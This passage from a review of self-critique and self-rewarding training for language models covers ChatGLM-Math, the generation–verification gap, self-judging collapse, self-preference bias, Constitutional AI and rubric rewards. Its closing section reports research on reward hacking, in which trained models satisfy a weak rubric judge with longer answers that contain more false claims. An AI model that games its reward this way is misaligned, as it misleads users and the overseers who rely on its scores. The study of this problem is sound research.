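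The model's English performance barely changed, with an MT-Bench score of 8.05 before training, 8.03 after RFT and 8.08 after DPO. Xu and colleagues count this as a success, since more than 90% of the added data were in Chinese. MT-Bench includes some mathematics, so a gain there could have hidden a small loss elsewhere, but there is no sign of a large one.

The multiple-choice tests moved much more:

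| Test | Before | After RFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.3 | 65.9 | 66.5 |
| C-Eval | 60.2 | 75.1 | 76.9 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | 65.6 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 77.7 | 92.4 | 92.2 |

Xu and colleagues say only that these tests show no significant decline, though the C-Eval score rose by nearly 17 points. Mathematics problems can't have taught the model much law or history. More likely, training on exam questions helped it use what it already knew, by working through the options or giving its choice in the expected form. Results for ChatGLM3-6B-Base support this explanation. Zeng and colleagues report that it scored 61.4 on MMLU, 69.0 on C-Eval and 67.5 on CMMLU, all higher than the much larger starting model. Either the larger model knew much more than its scores showed, or the two reports tested their models differently.

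Even keeping language ability steady was a good result at the time. Xu and colleagues compare their ChatGLM model with three 34-billion-parameter mathematics models that use code or other tools. These three scored 43.6 to 51.0 on MATH, ahead of the ChatGLM model's 40.6, but only 2.32 to 5.45 on MT-Bench, where the general chat version of their base model scored 6.47. The ChatGLM model had a different base, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training method, but it shows how much conversational ability a specialised model could lose.

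### What caused the language gain?

The best explanation for why language performance did not fall much is that the RFT mixture included the original SFT data, which kept training the model on everyday tasks. Xu and colleagues say they tested the effect of leaving this data out, but they published no experiment that does so, so we cannot tell how far language performance would have fallen without it.

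The SFT data explain less of the rise in AlignBench, because nearly all of that rise came in the DPO stage, after RFT. The paper is inconsistent about whether the additional training data were all mathematical. Its appendix says they were, but the ablation describes adding mathematical pairs to general DPO data. If the finished model was trained on both, the general pairs could have produced most of the language gain. Preference training often improves language scores without any mathematical data. DeepSeek's chat model gained 0.49 on the same language score from DPO, compared with 0.38 here.

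Another possibility is that only the mathematical pairs were involved and that they changed the model's style. Training on pairs that favour complete, well-organised solutions may make all of a model's answers more complete and better organised. GPT-4 would probably rate such answers higher, and users might too. But GPT-4 might also rate answers higher just for being longer, and Xu and colleagues don't report how long the answers were before and after training.

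Better reasoning could also have helped with other tasks. This is a plausible explanation for the 0.63 rise in professional knowledge, but a less obvious one for the larger rise in writing.

Xu and colleagues trained a version with general DPO pairs and no mathematical ones, but published only its mathematics scores. Its AlignBench score would have helped show how much the mathematical pairs contributed to the gain in language. A score close to 7.80 would mean they contributed little, and one near 7.42 would mean they contributed nearly all of it.

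The evidence suggests that the model improved a lot at mathematics, and that a training recipe that included general data avoided a broad loss of language ability. This is a narrower claim than the one in the paper's abstract. The evidence does not show that self-critique on mathematics improves language.

### The same method on LLaMA 3

In a later version of the paper, Xu and colleagues applied their method to Meta's LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and compared it with RFT alone and with STaR. This model still had its mathematics training, so the experiment avoids one weakness of the main result.

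| Test | Before | RFT | STaR | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.6 | 79.2 | 83.7 | 84.2 |
| MATH | 33.6 | 35.2 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| Math23K (Chinese) | 63.4 | 57.7 | 65.1 | 80.9 |
| Ape210k, 500 questions | 73.6 | 65.4 | 72.8 | 84.2 |
| Cmath | 74.3 | 69.2 | 68.3 | 83.5 |
| Average | 64.5 | 61.3 | 66.0 | 75.3 |

The full method's average score is far higher than the others', mostly because of its results on the Chinese tests. It beat STaR by an average of 14 points on the three Chinese sets, compared with 0.5 points on GSM8K and 3.4 on MATH.

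Differences in training data explain at least some of that. Xu and colleagues trained the RFT version only on questions from GSM8K and MATH, both in English, while the full method also used Chinese exam papers and problems from the internet. The RFT version improved in English and got worse in Chinese, as one might expect. Its average of 61.3 is therefore a poor measure of RFT as a method.

STaR, which Xu and colleagues ran with rationalisation, is a fairer comparison because it used the same corpus and amount of data. They think it did badly in Chinese because many of the Chinese reference answers were poor, so the hints did not help the model find a sound solution. That is a reasonable argument for a critic that can compare different solutions, although the critic reads the same reference answers and could repeat their mistakes.

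On seven further tests, which Xu and colleagues treat as unfamiliar to the model, the average score was 61.6 before training, 70.0 with STaR and 72.5 with the full method. STaR, which uses no critic, achieved more than three-quarters of the full method's improvement and scored higher than it on one of the seven tests.

Xu and colleagues do not say which critic scored the LLaMA answers. If it was the ChatGLM-based Math-Critique, a model four times as large was selecting the training data for a smaller one from another company. That would be a useful result about learning from an outside judge, but not about self-critique. They also give no AlignBench or MT-Bench scores for the LLaMA models, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether language improved alongside mathematics.

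### The benchmarks and the method since 2024

These scores predate much stronger models. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a later report from the same company and university, gives scores between 96.7 and 99.2 for eight leading models on a 500-problem sample of MATH. The finished ChatGLM model of 2024 had scored about 41. The later report also states that nearly all flagship models perform at a similar level on MMLU, where GLM-4.5 scores 90.0. When scores are this close to the maximum, the tests can no longer separate strong models or show which of two good training methods is better.

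Zhipu's headline tests have changed accordingly. *GLM-5* (2026) leads with eight benchmarks that cover difficult academic questions, software repair, web research and other long tasks. In one, the model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The 2024 experiment used none of these benchmarks. The model card for *GLM-5.3*, a successor, describes coding tasks with a million-token context window.

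Xu and colleagues say that they used the method as one component in developing GLM-4, the company's main model in 2024. Zeng and colleagues confirm that it was among the techniques behind the ChatGLM family, but they don't measure its contribution. They also report that real human prompts and interactions, rather than model-written responses, were vital to quality in SFT, a finding in some tension with training a model on its own answers.

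Several parts of the ChatGLM-Math pipeline reappear in *GLM-4.5*, which does not cite it. Zhipu's developers trained separate expert models for reasoning, agent tasks and chat, sampled answers from them, filtered those answers, and trained a single model on the rest. They verified correctness when a question had an objective answer and used reward models when it did not. To score instruction-following, they combined fixed rules, a reward model and a critique model. They credit this combination with reducing the model's opportunities to game its reward.

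The main change was that online reinforcement learning replaced the single round of DPO on stored pairs. This also made it possible to use much harder questions. In experiments with a smaller model, training switched partway through to problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts but could solve at least once in 512. Scores on a competition test kept rising, while a run that stayed with moderately difficult problems levelled off. The ChatGLM-Math filter would have removed most of those harder problems.

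*GLM-5* keeps model judges, but in mathematics they mark an answer as right or wrong instead of scoring it from 1 to 10. Its developers selected problems that their previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2, could solve. For general conversation, they added answers written by human experts, because optimising on model-written text alone tended to make the writing verbose and formulaic. They still found that training for one goal after another weakened earlier skills, so they added a final stage to recover them.

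Developers now use automated judges to check training tasks as well as answers. SiliconANGLE reported in August 2026 that the developers of GLM-5.3 used a separate "judge agent" to check that tasks were solvable before the model attempted them.

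## How reliable is a model as the judge of its own answers?

Unlike Math-Critique, the judge in a closed loop has no reference answers, so it can use only what the model already knows. Training on its judgments still improves some models, though usually less than training on true labels would, and makes others much worse. The result depends heavily on how good the judge is at the start and whether training changes the judge along with the solver.

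### Why a model can learn from its own verdicts

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, which may be one reason a model can learn from judging its own answers, even though it judges them with the same knowledge it used to write them. In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights." To check the answer that Ann is a knight and Ben a knave, you only need to confirm that it makes Ann's statement true and Ben's false. With eight people there are 256 possible answers, but if each person makes one statement, checking any one answer takes only eight steps.

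Song and colleagues named this advantage the *generation–verification gap* in a 2024 paper, *Mind the Gap*. It is the improvement in a model's average answer when the model's own verdicts decide which answers to keep. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p, and its judge accepts a fraction a of the right answers and a fraction b of the wrong ones. The share of right answers among those it accepts is

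pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

and the gap is this share minus p. The race-track policy gives the correct answer 60% of the time. If the judge accepts 52% of right answers and 42% of wrong ones, 65% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 5 points. If it accepts 62% and 18%, the share rises to 84% and the gap to 24 points.

The gap is positive whenever the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, so a judge can be useful without being accurate. The first judge in this example is correct only 54% of the time, while a judge that accepted every answer would be correct 60% of the time but would not help.

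The other explanation is *sharpening*, which Huang and colleagues described in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024). A model may give the right answer more often than any other answer and still be wrong much of the time. Training can then make the answers the model already rates most highly more likely, so it gives its best answer more reliably.

In the simplest version, the reward for an answer is its log-likelihood under the model. With β = 1, the factor exp(r/β) from the DPO derivation equals the answer's old probability, so each round of training squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The table treats all the other answers to the race-track question as a single answer.

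| | 7.85 (correct) | 3.93 | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After one round | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| After two rounds | 0.94 | 0.06 | below 0.001 |

Two rounds raise accuracy from 60% to 94% without any outside information. But if the model had started with a probability of 0.60 for 3.93 and 0.30 for 7.85, the same two rounds would have left it wrong 94% of the time.

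### The first self-rewarding models

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from a team at Meta and New York University, made self-judging popular. The team first trained Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and human ratings. The model then wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them out of five, and the team used DPO to train it on the best and worst. On AlpacaEval 2, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Its agreement with human rankings also rose, from 78.7% to 81.7%, so its judging seemed to improve along with its answers. However, the average answer more than doubled in length, and GPT-4, which judged the comparison, tends to favour longer answers.

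*Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, published later that year, added a third task for the model, judging its own judgements. The model trained on the better judgements as well as the better answers. Llama 3 8B Instruct's win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, and from 20.6% to 29.1% on Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests.

A win rate does not show whether self-judging leads a model to correct answers. For that, researchers need questions with answers they can check.

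### How close does it come to true labels?

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, studied this with knights-and-knaves puzzles, mainly using Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The model answered each training puzzle eight times, then judged every answer 16 times under a different prompt. The researchers labeled an answer right if at least 60% of the verdicts accepted it, labeled it wrong if at least 60% rejected it, and dropped the rest. They then paired right answers with wrong ones and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. In comparison runs, they replaced the model's verdicts with an oracle that checked each answer exactly against the true solution.

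The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0 |
| One self-judged round | 40.7 |
| Three self-judged rounds | 44.1 |
| One round with true labels | 46.6 |
| One self-judged round, then one with true labels | 53.2 |

One round of training on self-judged answers produced 62% of the gain from one round of training on true labels. Three self-judged rounds produced 84% of that gain, but this comparison favors self-judging because it had three times as much training. Accuracy also improved on puzzles with six to eight people, which were larger than any in the training set. It rose from 10.3% to 17.5% after one self-judged round and to 19.7% after three.

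The order of the rounds matters. In another experiment, the second round used puzzles with four or five people. When that round used true labels, the model reached 53.3%, whether the first round had used true labels or self-judging. When true labels came first and self-judging second, it finished between 45.4% and 48.0%, depending on how strict the judge was. It had already reached 46.6% before the self-judged round, so that round added almost nothing. These results favour self-judging first, at least on these puzzles, although Qi and colleagues suggest that developers with few labels might try supervised training first and self-judging afterwards.

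Qi and colleagues also had the judge explain its objections and the model revise its answer, up to four times. When the judge rejected one version and accepted the next, they used the two as a pair for DPO. Training on these pairs raised the 4B model to 42.2% and worked especially well for the 12B model, which rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% with true labels. They describe this as 98.5% of oracle performance, but most of that figure is accuracy the model had before training. Revision produced 87% of the improvement that true labels did. That is still impressive for a closed loop, and the remaining 0.8-point difference is within the variation between test runs.

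The other models gained much less. Gemma 1B rose from 7.8% to 8.4% with the strictest of four judging thresholds and got worse with the other three. With true labels, it reached 12.5%. Size is not the only factor, because Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 17.3% to 19.4%, compared with 30.6% with true labels.

The judges' verdicts help to explain the difference between the two smaller Gemma models. Qi and colleagues tested each judge on 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones:

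| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B, before training | 26 | 21 |
| Gemma 4B, after one round | 31 | 9 |
| Gemma 1B, before training | 16 | 15 |
| Gemma 1B, after one round | 18 | 11 |

Qi and colleagues emphasise that the 1B judge rejected most of the right answers, which left few good examples to train on. A more basic problem was that it accepted right answers hardly any more often than wrong ones, so its generation–verification gap was close to zero. The 4B judge started with a small advantage, which could be chance in a sample of this size. It became much better at rejecting wrong answers, even though the training taught the model only to solve puzzles, not to judge solutions.

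Revision can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In a sample of 100 answers from the 4B model, one round of revision corrected 27 wrong answers but spoiled 12 right ones. For the 1B model, revision spoiled about as many answers as it corrected.

### Does the model learn anything new?

If self-judging only sharpens a model, it should improve the model's first attempts but not let it solve problems it could never solve before. Qi and colleagues tested this by having Gemma 4B attempt each problem 32 times and counting the problems it solved at least once.

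| | Puzzles, one attempt | Puzzles, 32 attempts | MATH500, one attempt | MATH500, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.0 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 93.8 |
| One round | 40.7 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 94.2 |
| Three rounds | 44.1 | 78.8 | 78.3 | 94.0 |

The success rate within 32 attempts hardly changed, which supports the sharpening account. But the puzzles are a poor test of it because many can be solved by guessing. A puzzle with three people has only eight possible answers, and one with eight people has 256. With 32 random guesses at each puzzle, someone would solve about 60% of the test set at least once. The MATH500 result is harder to explain by guessing, although first-attempt accuracy rose by only 2.5 points there. Qi and colleagues do not give the corresponding figures for training on true labels, so it is unclear whether those labels would have helped the model solve problems it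 could not already solve either.

The MATH500 scores come from models trained on about 20,000 broader reasoning questions, including proofs and science problems. One round of this training raised Gemma 4B's score on table-based word problems by 2.9 points but barely changed its GSM8K score. Increasing the data to 40,000 pairs helped little further and lowered two of the scores.

Qi and colleagues suspect that the judge could not tell a plausible but flawed argument from a sound one in open-ended problems. It seemed much better on ordinary mathematics. In a sample of 60 MATH problems, Gemma 4B gave the correct verdict 81% to 89% of the time, depending on the prompt, compared with 53% to 60% on the puzzles. However, the model already solves about three-quarters of MATH500, so a judge that accepted every answer would probably have been correct about three-quarters of the time. The puzzles left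 more room for improvement, even though the judge was less accurate on them.

### What happens when the judge changes with the solver

A model that judges itself uses the same weights to answer and to judge, so any update to its answers can also change its verdicts. In Gemma 4B, this improved the judging. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) investigates what happens when the verdicts start out less reliable.

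They measured how often a model's verdicts on its own current answers matched those of an oracle, OpenAI's GPT-5. Using current answers matters because a judge that does well on the model's earlier answers may do badly on the ones it writes after training. Their main task was safety, where the judge decides whether an answer to a possibly harmful question is acceptable. Llama 3.1 8B began with 84.8% agreement, and the oracle approved 89.9% of its answers.

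Zhu and colleagues then lowered the agreement by reversing some of the correct verdicts in the first round and let the model train on its own judgements for three rounds.

| Initial agreement with the oracle (%) | Change in approved answers (points) |
|---|---|
| 84.8 (unaltered) | +2.3 |
| 80.6 | +0.3 |
| 76.3 | −6.1 |
| 72.1 | −13.3 |
| 17.0 | −78.3 |

For this model and task, self-judging stopped helping when agreement fell to about 80%, and below that it did increasing harm. The threshold varies by model and task, so a developer cannot apply one model's threshold to another. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B began with 71.8% agreement and collapsed without any tampering, as its share of approved answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. It improved consistently only when the researchers corrected at least 30% of its wrong verdicts. Qwen3 4B started with 78.5% agreement on a set of science questions and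 still improved slightly.

To find the cause of the collapse, Zhu and colleagues ran a control experiment with a frozen judge. Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B went through the same first round with the same corrupted verdicts. After that, one copy continued to judge its own answers. The other also continued to train, but the frozen original model judged its answers.

With an initial agreement of 72.1%, the copy that judged itself lost a further 12.8 points after the first round, while the copy with the frozen judge lost 0.1. With an initial agreement of 17.0%, the further losses were 48.8 and 6.0 points. In the 72.1% case, the corrupted verdicts had caused a loss of only about half a point in the first round. Nearly all the loss came later, as bad updates made the judge worse and the worse judge led to more bad updates.

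A frozen judge can't improve, but this made little difference here. Without corrupted verdicts, the model with a frozen judge finished with 91.5% of its answers approved, compared with 92.2% for the model that judged itself. Zhu and colleagues also found that hostile changes to the training questions alone could cause a collapse.

ChatGLM-Math is closer to the setup with a frozen judge, because Math-Critique stays fixed while the chat model trains. The critic's 90.5% accuracy is well above the range in which Llama 3.1 8B had problems, though grading mathematics against a known solution is a very different task from judging safety. Xu and colleagues suggest building the next critic from the fine-tuned chat model, which would weaken the protection of a fixed critic because errors from one round could carry over to the next round's judge.

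Developers can watch for a collapse without labelling much data. Zhu and colleagues compared a healthy run, in which agreement was 91.1%, with a failing one at 74.4%. Samples of 32 labelled answers gave average estimates of 90.5% and 73.3%, with standard deviations of 3.0 and 4.3 points, which is usually enough to tell the two runs apart. With 256 labels, the standard deviations fell below 2 points. The labels still have to come from people or a stronger model, so this check means the loop is no longer fully closed.

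### Choosing between correct answers

A critic that scores answers from 1 to 10 can also rank correct answers against each other, which a check of the final result cannot do. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) tested whether a model's own ranking of such answers is worth training on. They used 2,302 GSM8K questions that Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model, had solved in all eight attempts. A judge compared the attempts in pairs, and the researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer the attempt with the most wins to the one with the fewest.

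They compared the self-judge with a stronger model from the same family, with random scores, and with a measure of the model's certainty as it wrote each answer. They also tried a second training method, which learns from the ranking of all eight attempts instead of only the best and worst. The table shows the change from the original accuracy of 67.8%.

| Source of the ranking | DPO (points) | Training on the full ranking (points) |
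|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge, Qwen3-30B | +7.7 | +2.5 |
| Model's certainty | +3.3 | +2.7 |
| Self-judge | +1.5 | −12.4 |
| Random scores | −0.1 | −3.3 |

The self-judge was worse than uninformative on these questions. Training on its full ranking did far more harm than training on a random one (second column), and its rankings correlated negatively with the stronger judge's (−0.2). The 1.5-point gain under DPO therefore probably has little to do with good judgement.

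On long additions and subtractions, the same small model was a better judge. Its rankings correlated weakly with the stronger judge's (0.19), and training on the full ranking raised accuracy from 10.6% to 21.2%, compared with 19.4% for plain fine-tuning on correct answers. Hiss and colleagues also repeated the GSM8K experiment with the instruction-tuned version of the model, which starts at 84.3%. Neither judge's rankings changed that score by more than 0.2 points, so even good rankings of correct answers may do little to improve a model that has already had this kind of training.

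These results matter for how ChatGLM-Math chooses its pairs. Most of the useful information in a pair comes from the contrast between a right answer and a wrong one, and the reference answer makes that contrast fairly reliable. A preference between two right answers depends much more on the critic's own judgment.

### A preference for familiar answers

Language models tend to rate their own writing more highly than other judges do, which researchers call *self-preference bias*. Wataoka and colleagues, in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), traced it largely to familiarity. The judges in their study favoured text that was predictable to them, whether or not they had written it.

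If a judge scored all of its own model's answers too high by the same amount, this would do little harm in a self-critique pipeline. Every candidate comes from the same model, so the extra points cancel when the judge compares two of them. A preference for predictable text does not cancel, because some candidates are more predictable than others. If the model often gives 3.93 metres as the answer to the race-track question, a judge with this bias may prefer that familiar mistake to an unusual but correct derivation, and training will then make the mistake more common.

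Predictability is sometimes a useful guide, however. In the GSM8K experiment, ranking answers by the model's certainty worked better than asking the model to judge them, and the certainty ranking correlated at 0.56 with the stronger judge's ranking. But the same ranking lowered the instruction-tuned model's score by 2.2 points. Hiss and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning had already made that model very certain, so making it more certain no longer helped.

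In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical theory on this kind of preference. Their reward is the model's own log-probability for an answer, as in the sharpening example above, so no judge reads the answer or writes a verdict.

They measure the quality of the starting model with a number, κ. To compute it, they divide 1 by the probability of the model's most likely answer to each question, then average the results over all questions. For the race-track policy, κ is 1/0.6 = 1.67, and it falls to 1.28 after one round of sharpening and 1.06 after two. Real answers are much longer, which makes κ far larger. If an answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each token a probability of 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of 0.6%, and κ is about 170.

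Fu and colleagues prove two main results. The first is that a single round can fail badly when κ is large. In the worst case, the failure rate is at least of the order of

√(κ ln|Π| / n)

where n is the number of training samples and |Π| is the number of policies that training could choose from. The second result is that repeated rounds overcome a poor start. The influence of the initial κ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and the error that remains falls in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

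A round fails on a question if the new model gives its own most likely answer a probability of one half or less. Fu and colleagues chose this threshold because a model below it can miss its most likely answer when it writes one token at a time. Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.4, and two others, each with 0.3, share a different first word. A model that always picks the most likely next word will start with the shared word, which has a probability of 0.6, and never reach the most likely answer.

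By this definition, a model that gives 3.93 metres with a probability of 0.94 has succeeded. The theory explains how self-rewarding can make a model more consistent, but the model becomes more accurate only on questions where its most likely answer is already correct. The failures of Gemma 1B and Llama 3.2 3B are therefore compatible with the theory, even though it predicts recovery from a poor start. Fu and colleagues also assume that, in every round, the model keeps a minimum level of confidence and has one answer clearly more probable than the rest.

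### How many wrong verdicts can training absorb?

Training can work well even with an unreliable judge. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions with a dozen judges. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and the judge decided which criteria the answer met. The researchers measured how well each judge agreed with three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and used the same three to grade the trained Qwen3 models.

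The table gives some of the results for Qwen3 8B on the harder medical questions. The F1 score combines two measures of agreement: the share of criteria marked as met that really are met, and the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met. The F1 score and the final score each have a maximum of 1.

| Judge used in training | Agreement (F1) | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
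| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 8B (self-judge) | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| No training | – | 0.16 |

Apart from the self-judge, even the worst judge in the table produced an improvement, and judges with quite different levels of agreement produced similar scores. Gemma 4 26B tied for the best result and cost about $0.45 per 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 would have cost about $133, but Plesner and colleagues did not train a model with it as the judge, so they could not measure whether the extra cost would improve the result. However, the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, fell from 0.08 to 0.03 with LFM2 24B as its judge and ended up writing answers about one token long.

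A judge's average error rate is a poor guide because some errors matter much more than others. Plesner and colleagues trained with GRPO, which scores each answer relative to the others for the same question, so a judge that is equally harsh on all of them changes nothing. Random mistakes weaken the training signal, but over many questions the better answers still tend to score higher. In an earlier experiment that Plesner and colleagues cite, randomly reversing up to 20% of software test results lowered performance by only about one point. The same number of errors would do more harm if the judge consistently favoured one kind of bad answer, because the model can learn to produce that kind.

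This tolerance is consistent with the collapses Zhu and colleagues observed. Their model also did not collapse after a first round in which 28% of the verdicts were wrong, as long as the judge stayed fixed afterwards. Most of the judges in the rubric experiments were separate models, so a bad update to the policy could not make the judges' later verdicts worse.

The exception was Qwen3 8B judging its own answers. It agreed with the expensive models as often as Gemma 4 26B did, but training on its own verdicts halved its score, from 0.16 to 0.08. Its verdicts also lowered the scores of two smaller models trained on them, from 0.15 to 0.09 and from 0.08 to 0.06, which self-preference would not explain. One possible clue is that in an early test it failed to return a usable verdict on 8% of the criteria, which hardly ever happened with most of the other judges. Plesner and colleagues found that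 training had collapsed or barely progressed in these runs, but they did not determine why.

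## How can a model criticise work that has no reference answer?

Most of the critics in the earlier sections needed a known answer, either while judging or during training. An essay, a piece of medical advice or a refusal to help with a crime has no such answer. Many versions can be good, and each may be strong in some respects, such as accuracy, but weak in others, such as completeness or clarity. Proofs raise a different problem. A proof is either valid or not, but valid and invalid attempts both end with the statement to be proved, so a critic can't tell them apart by checking the final line.

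Without a reference answer, developers need something else to judge against. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that the less feedback depends on independent evidence, the easier it is to exploit. The methods below differ considerably in how much they rely on such evidence.

### Written principles

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, replaces the reference answer with a short list of principles in plain English, such as preferring the less harmful answer. Its first stage uses criticism to produce better examples:

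1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that someone wrote to provoke a harmful reply.
2. The model reads a principle, drawn at random from the list, and criticises its answer in that light.
3. It rewrites the answer, then repeats the process with other principles.
4. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

The second stage produces preferences:

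1. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt.
2. A model reads a principle and chooses the answer that fits it better.
3. Developers train a reward model on these choices, together with human choices about helpfulness.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable.

People supplied labels for helpfulness but not for harmlessness. The written criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were usually less harmful. Larger models did about as well when they rewrote answers without criticising them first. Too much training in the second stage led the model to add stock phrases of reassurance, an early sign that it could learn what the judge rewarded instead of what the principles meant.

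Anthropic has kept the general idea, but in January 2026 it replaced its list of separate principles with a much longer text that explains the reasons behind them. It argued that a model needs to understand those reasons to act well in new situations. It also said that its model Claude uses the text to generate training data, including rankings of possible answers.

A principle that covers every question is often too vague to settle a particular one. For example, a judge cannot work out from "Be accurate" which dose of a drug is safe. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, compare a constitution to a prior in statistics, a starting view of what matters before the question is known. Once the judge has seen the question, it revises that view into a rubric.

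### Rubrics

Each criterion, or item, in a rubric has a weight. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Rubrics as Rewards*, the basic reward for an answer is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of item j, and cⱼ is 1 if a judge decides that the answer meets the item and 0 if not. A reference answer fits the same formula as a rubric with a single item, "the final answer is correct".

One of their training questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table applies the rubric to an invented answer that recommends the full 780.

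| Item | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the standard formula | 1.0 | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | no |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | no |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower safe dose | 0.7 | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | yes |
| Notes that the acidity is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | no |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | no |

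The answer earns 1.7 out of 5.3, or 0.32. A one-line answer that gives only the correct dose, 150 mEq, would earn 1.0 out of 5.3, or 0.19. The weighted sum therefore ranks a detailed answer with a dangerous dose above a bare answer with the correct one.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, which avoids fixed weights and worked better. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Compared with a judge that scored answers without a rubric, this version produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% on a multiple-choice science test.

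A smaller experiment used 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing:

| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers (SFT) | 20.4 |
| Judge with no rubric or reference | 23.9 |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0 |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9 |

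Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method beat a judge with a reference answer by only 0.3 points, though they describe the lead as significant. The result is still useful because a rubric written without a reference did about as well as the reference itself. The best rubrics did need references, but the rubric writer used them instead of the judge.

Rubrics written by a weaker model were only somewhat less effective. Without references, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2, while those from Qwen-7B-Instruct, which is the same size as the model being trained, led to 31.9. The exact weights of the rubric items also seemed to matter little. In another comparison, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8, whereas keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9.

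### How models exploit rubrics

A model can learn to satisfy the judge without writing better answers, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against one judge and grading its answers with a panel of three stronger judges: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

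With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated how much of the model's newly earned rubric credit, by weight, the judge had given wrongly, counting an error only when all three panel members rejected the item. During training, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions.

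A stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, kept the share between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weaker one made about seven times as many:

- In 36% of cases, the item had several parts and the answer met only some of them.
- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had only implied or had left out.
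- In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim.

The judge could easily make the first kind of mistake on the fourth item in the bicarbonate rubric. If it sees the steps to 780 mEq but overlooks the missing safe dose, the dangerous answer's score rises from 0.32 to 0.45.

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

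The likely cause is that rubrics mostly list things to include. Mahmoud and colleagues found that such items carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that penalise errors or unwanted material carried 8.6%. It is easy to list the facts a good answer should contain, but very hard to list every way it could mislead. As training went on, answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This is a correlation, and they did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would fix the problem. They cite an earlier proposal to add items that penalise attempts to fool the judge.

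HealthBench has a milder form of the same imbalance, with about 76% of its weight on things to include. Some of the HealthBench gains from rubric training may therefore come more from fuller answers than from better ones. The gain on the multiple-choice science test is harder to explain this way.

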